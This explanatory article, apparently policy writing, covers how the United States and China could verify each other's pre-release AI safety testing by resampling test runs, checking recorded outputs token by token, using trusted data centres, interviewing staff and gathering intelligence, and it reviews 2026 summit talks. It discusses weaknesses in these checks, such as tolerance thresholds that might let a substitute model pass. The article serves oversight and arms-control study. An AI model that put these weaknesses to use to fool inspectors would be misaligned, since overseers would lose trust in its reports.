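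Inspectors can usually catch made-up results by repeating a small sample of the tests. Suppose the 240,000 chip-hours of testing divide into 1,000 equal parts, and the developer made up the results of 100 of them. If the inspectors check 30 parts at random, they have a 96% chance of including at least one made-up result. Those 30 parts account for 7,200 chip-hours, so 100 similar chips could repeat them in three days.

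Because the chips round differently, the answers won't match perfectly, and one different word early on can change everything after it. The inspectors can instead feed in the recorded answer and check, token by token, whether the model was likely to choose what came next, which is also faster than generating the answer again. They still have to decide how much difference to allow, because too strict a limit will lead them to accuse honest developers, and too loose a limit might let a similar but safer model pass as the one under test.

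Baker and colleagues warn that a state might fake results it never computed, and they list better ways to detect such fakes as an open problem. For long written answers, the easiest way to produce text the model would probably have written is to run the model, and inspectors want to establish that the state did run it. Tests in which the model uses other software are harder to repeat, because the record must also include everything that software sent back.

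The trusted computers are the largest practical obstacle. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order". Under Baker and colleagues' plan, the inspecting state supplies, guards and operates the computers so that it can trust the results. The inspected state controls the room around them, limiting what data can leave, blocking radio signals and checking that nobody walks out with a storage device.

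The two states may also use different chips. An American inspector might not trust a Chinese chip to repeat a Chinese test accurately, in case its maker had designed it to detect inspections. The developer could convert its software to run on the inspector's chips, though this would add to the small differences between answers. Software on one chip could instead imitate the other, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing. A single part of the test that normally needs 240 chip-hours would then take 100 chips nearly three years.

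Once the trusted computers exist, the inspectors could also run agreed tests on the developer's model. With 500 chips, they could repeat all 20 days of automated testing. A rival might then care less about whether the developer had done that testing. But the developer would still need its own tests during training, when it can fix problems more easily, and the inspectors' results might come after release.

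As with signed records, neither approach shows how skilled human testers were or how hard they tried.

### What staff and intelligence agencies could add

People can provide evidence that a test was skipped, even if the test would have needed few chips. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named for some well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Far fewer people would know whether a particular test had run, but inspectors could ask to interview them.

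An interviewer could ask each tester separately which tests they ran, on which days, and who cancelled any tests. Testers who had agreed to lie would need to prepare matching answers to all these questions that also fit the computer records. A list of permitted questions would keep the interviews away from the model's design. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but they don't recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

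Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other state's permission. An intercepted message about a cancelled biology test could be stronger evidence than months of power readings. But the agency might be unwilling to show the message to anyone, since that could reveal how it was obtained. A third country would then have to take the accusation on trust.

Whistleblowing and interviews could start soon because they need no new technology. They may become less effective as AI takes over more of the work, since a developer that uses AI agents to run its tests has fewer employees who would notice a skipped test. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring that AI systems doing engineering work be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but people at the company could remove that training.

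### The risks of monitoring

A device attached to a rival's AI chips would be a very good place to hide spying equipment, which could copy weights or shut down a data centre during a crisis. Baker and colleagues therefore want both states to use the same simple design, publish it, and take apart a random sample of the devices. The inspected state would also control every connection a device could use to send or receive data.

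Declaring where the chips are carries a military risk, because an enemy could bomb the sites. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear missiles were.

Some proposals would go beyond checking and prevent chips from running without permission. Whoever issued the permissions could then switch off another country's AI industry, or a government could do the same to a company it disliked. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would reduce this danger. In another version, the inspected state issues its own permissions, and the inspectors can see what is running but can't stop it.

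Monitoring could also let governments learn far too much about what their own citizens do with computers. Baker and colleagues would protect against this mainly by counting only work that uses thousands of chips, which leaves small users alone. But safety tests are smaller than that, and inspectors who tried to account for every job of that size would have to watch nearly everything a company does, along with many universities and small firms. Inspecting only the jobs that a developer declares as tests avoids most of this intrusion.

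Legal and political objections could still block any of these methods. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only the technical feasibility of its methods, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

### Where the United States and China stand

The two governments have begun to talk about AI risks, but neither appears to have publicly proposed a way to check the other's testing.

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed how to keep criminals and other non-state groups from getting the most powerful models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead of China in AI.

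The September summit in Washington produced two agreements between the United States and China. One set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due in November. The other set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

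An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding after something goes wrong, but it gives neither side evidence about testing before a release. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements two months later still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Bessent came closest to addressing testing in a speech on 10 November, a week before the next summit. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange would help if it led to an agreed list of tests, which every method of checking needs, but sharing advice on how to test doesn't commit either country to follow it.

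Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Those limits could make chip accounting harder to negotiate, because a list of where China keeps its chips would help American officials find chips that had reached China illegally, as well as help inspectors verify an agreement.

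Rerunning tests would require much less disclosure, and the two countries could try it without building a trusted data centre. They could begin with a Chinese model whose weights are already public. Its developer would file dated records of some harmless tests, and American inspectors would repeat a random sample on their own chips. An American developer with a public model could do the same for Chinese inspectors.
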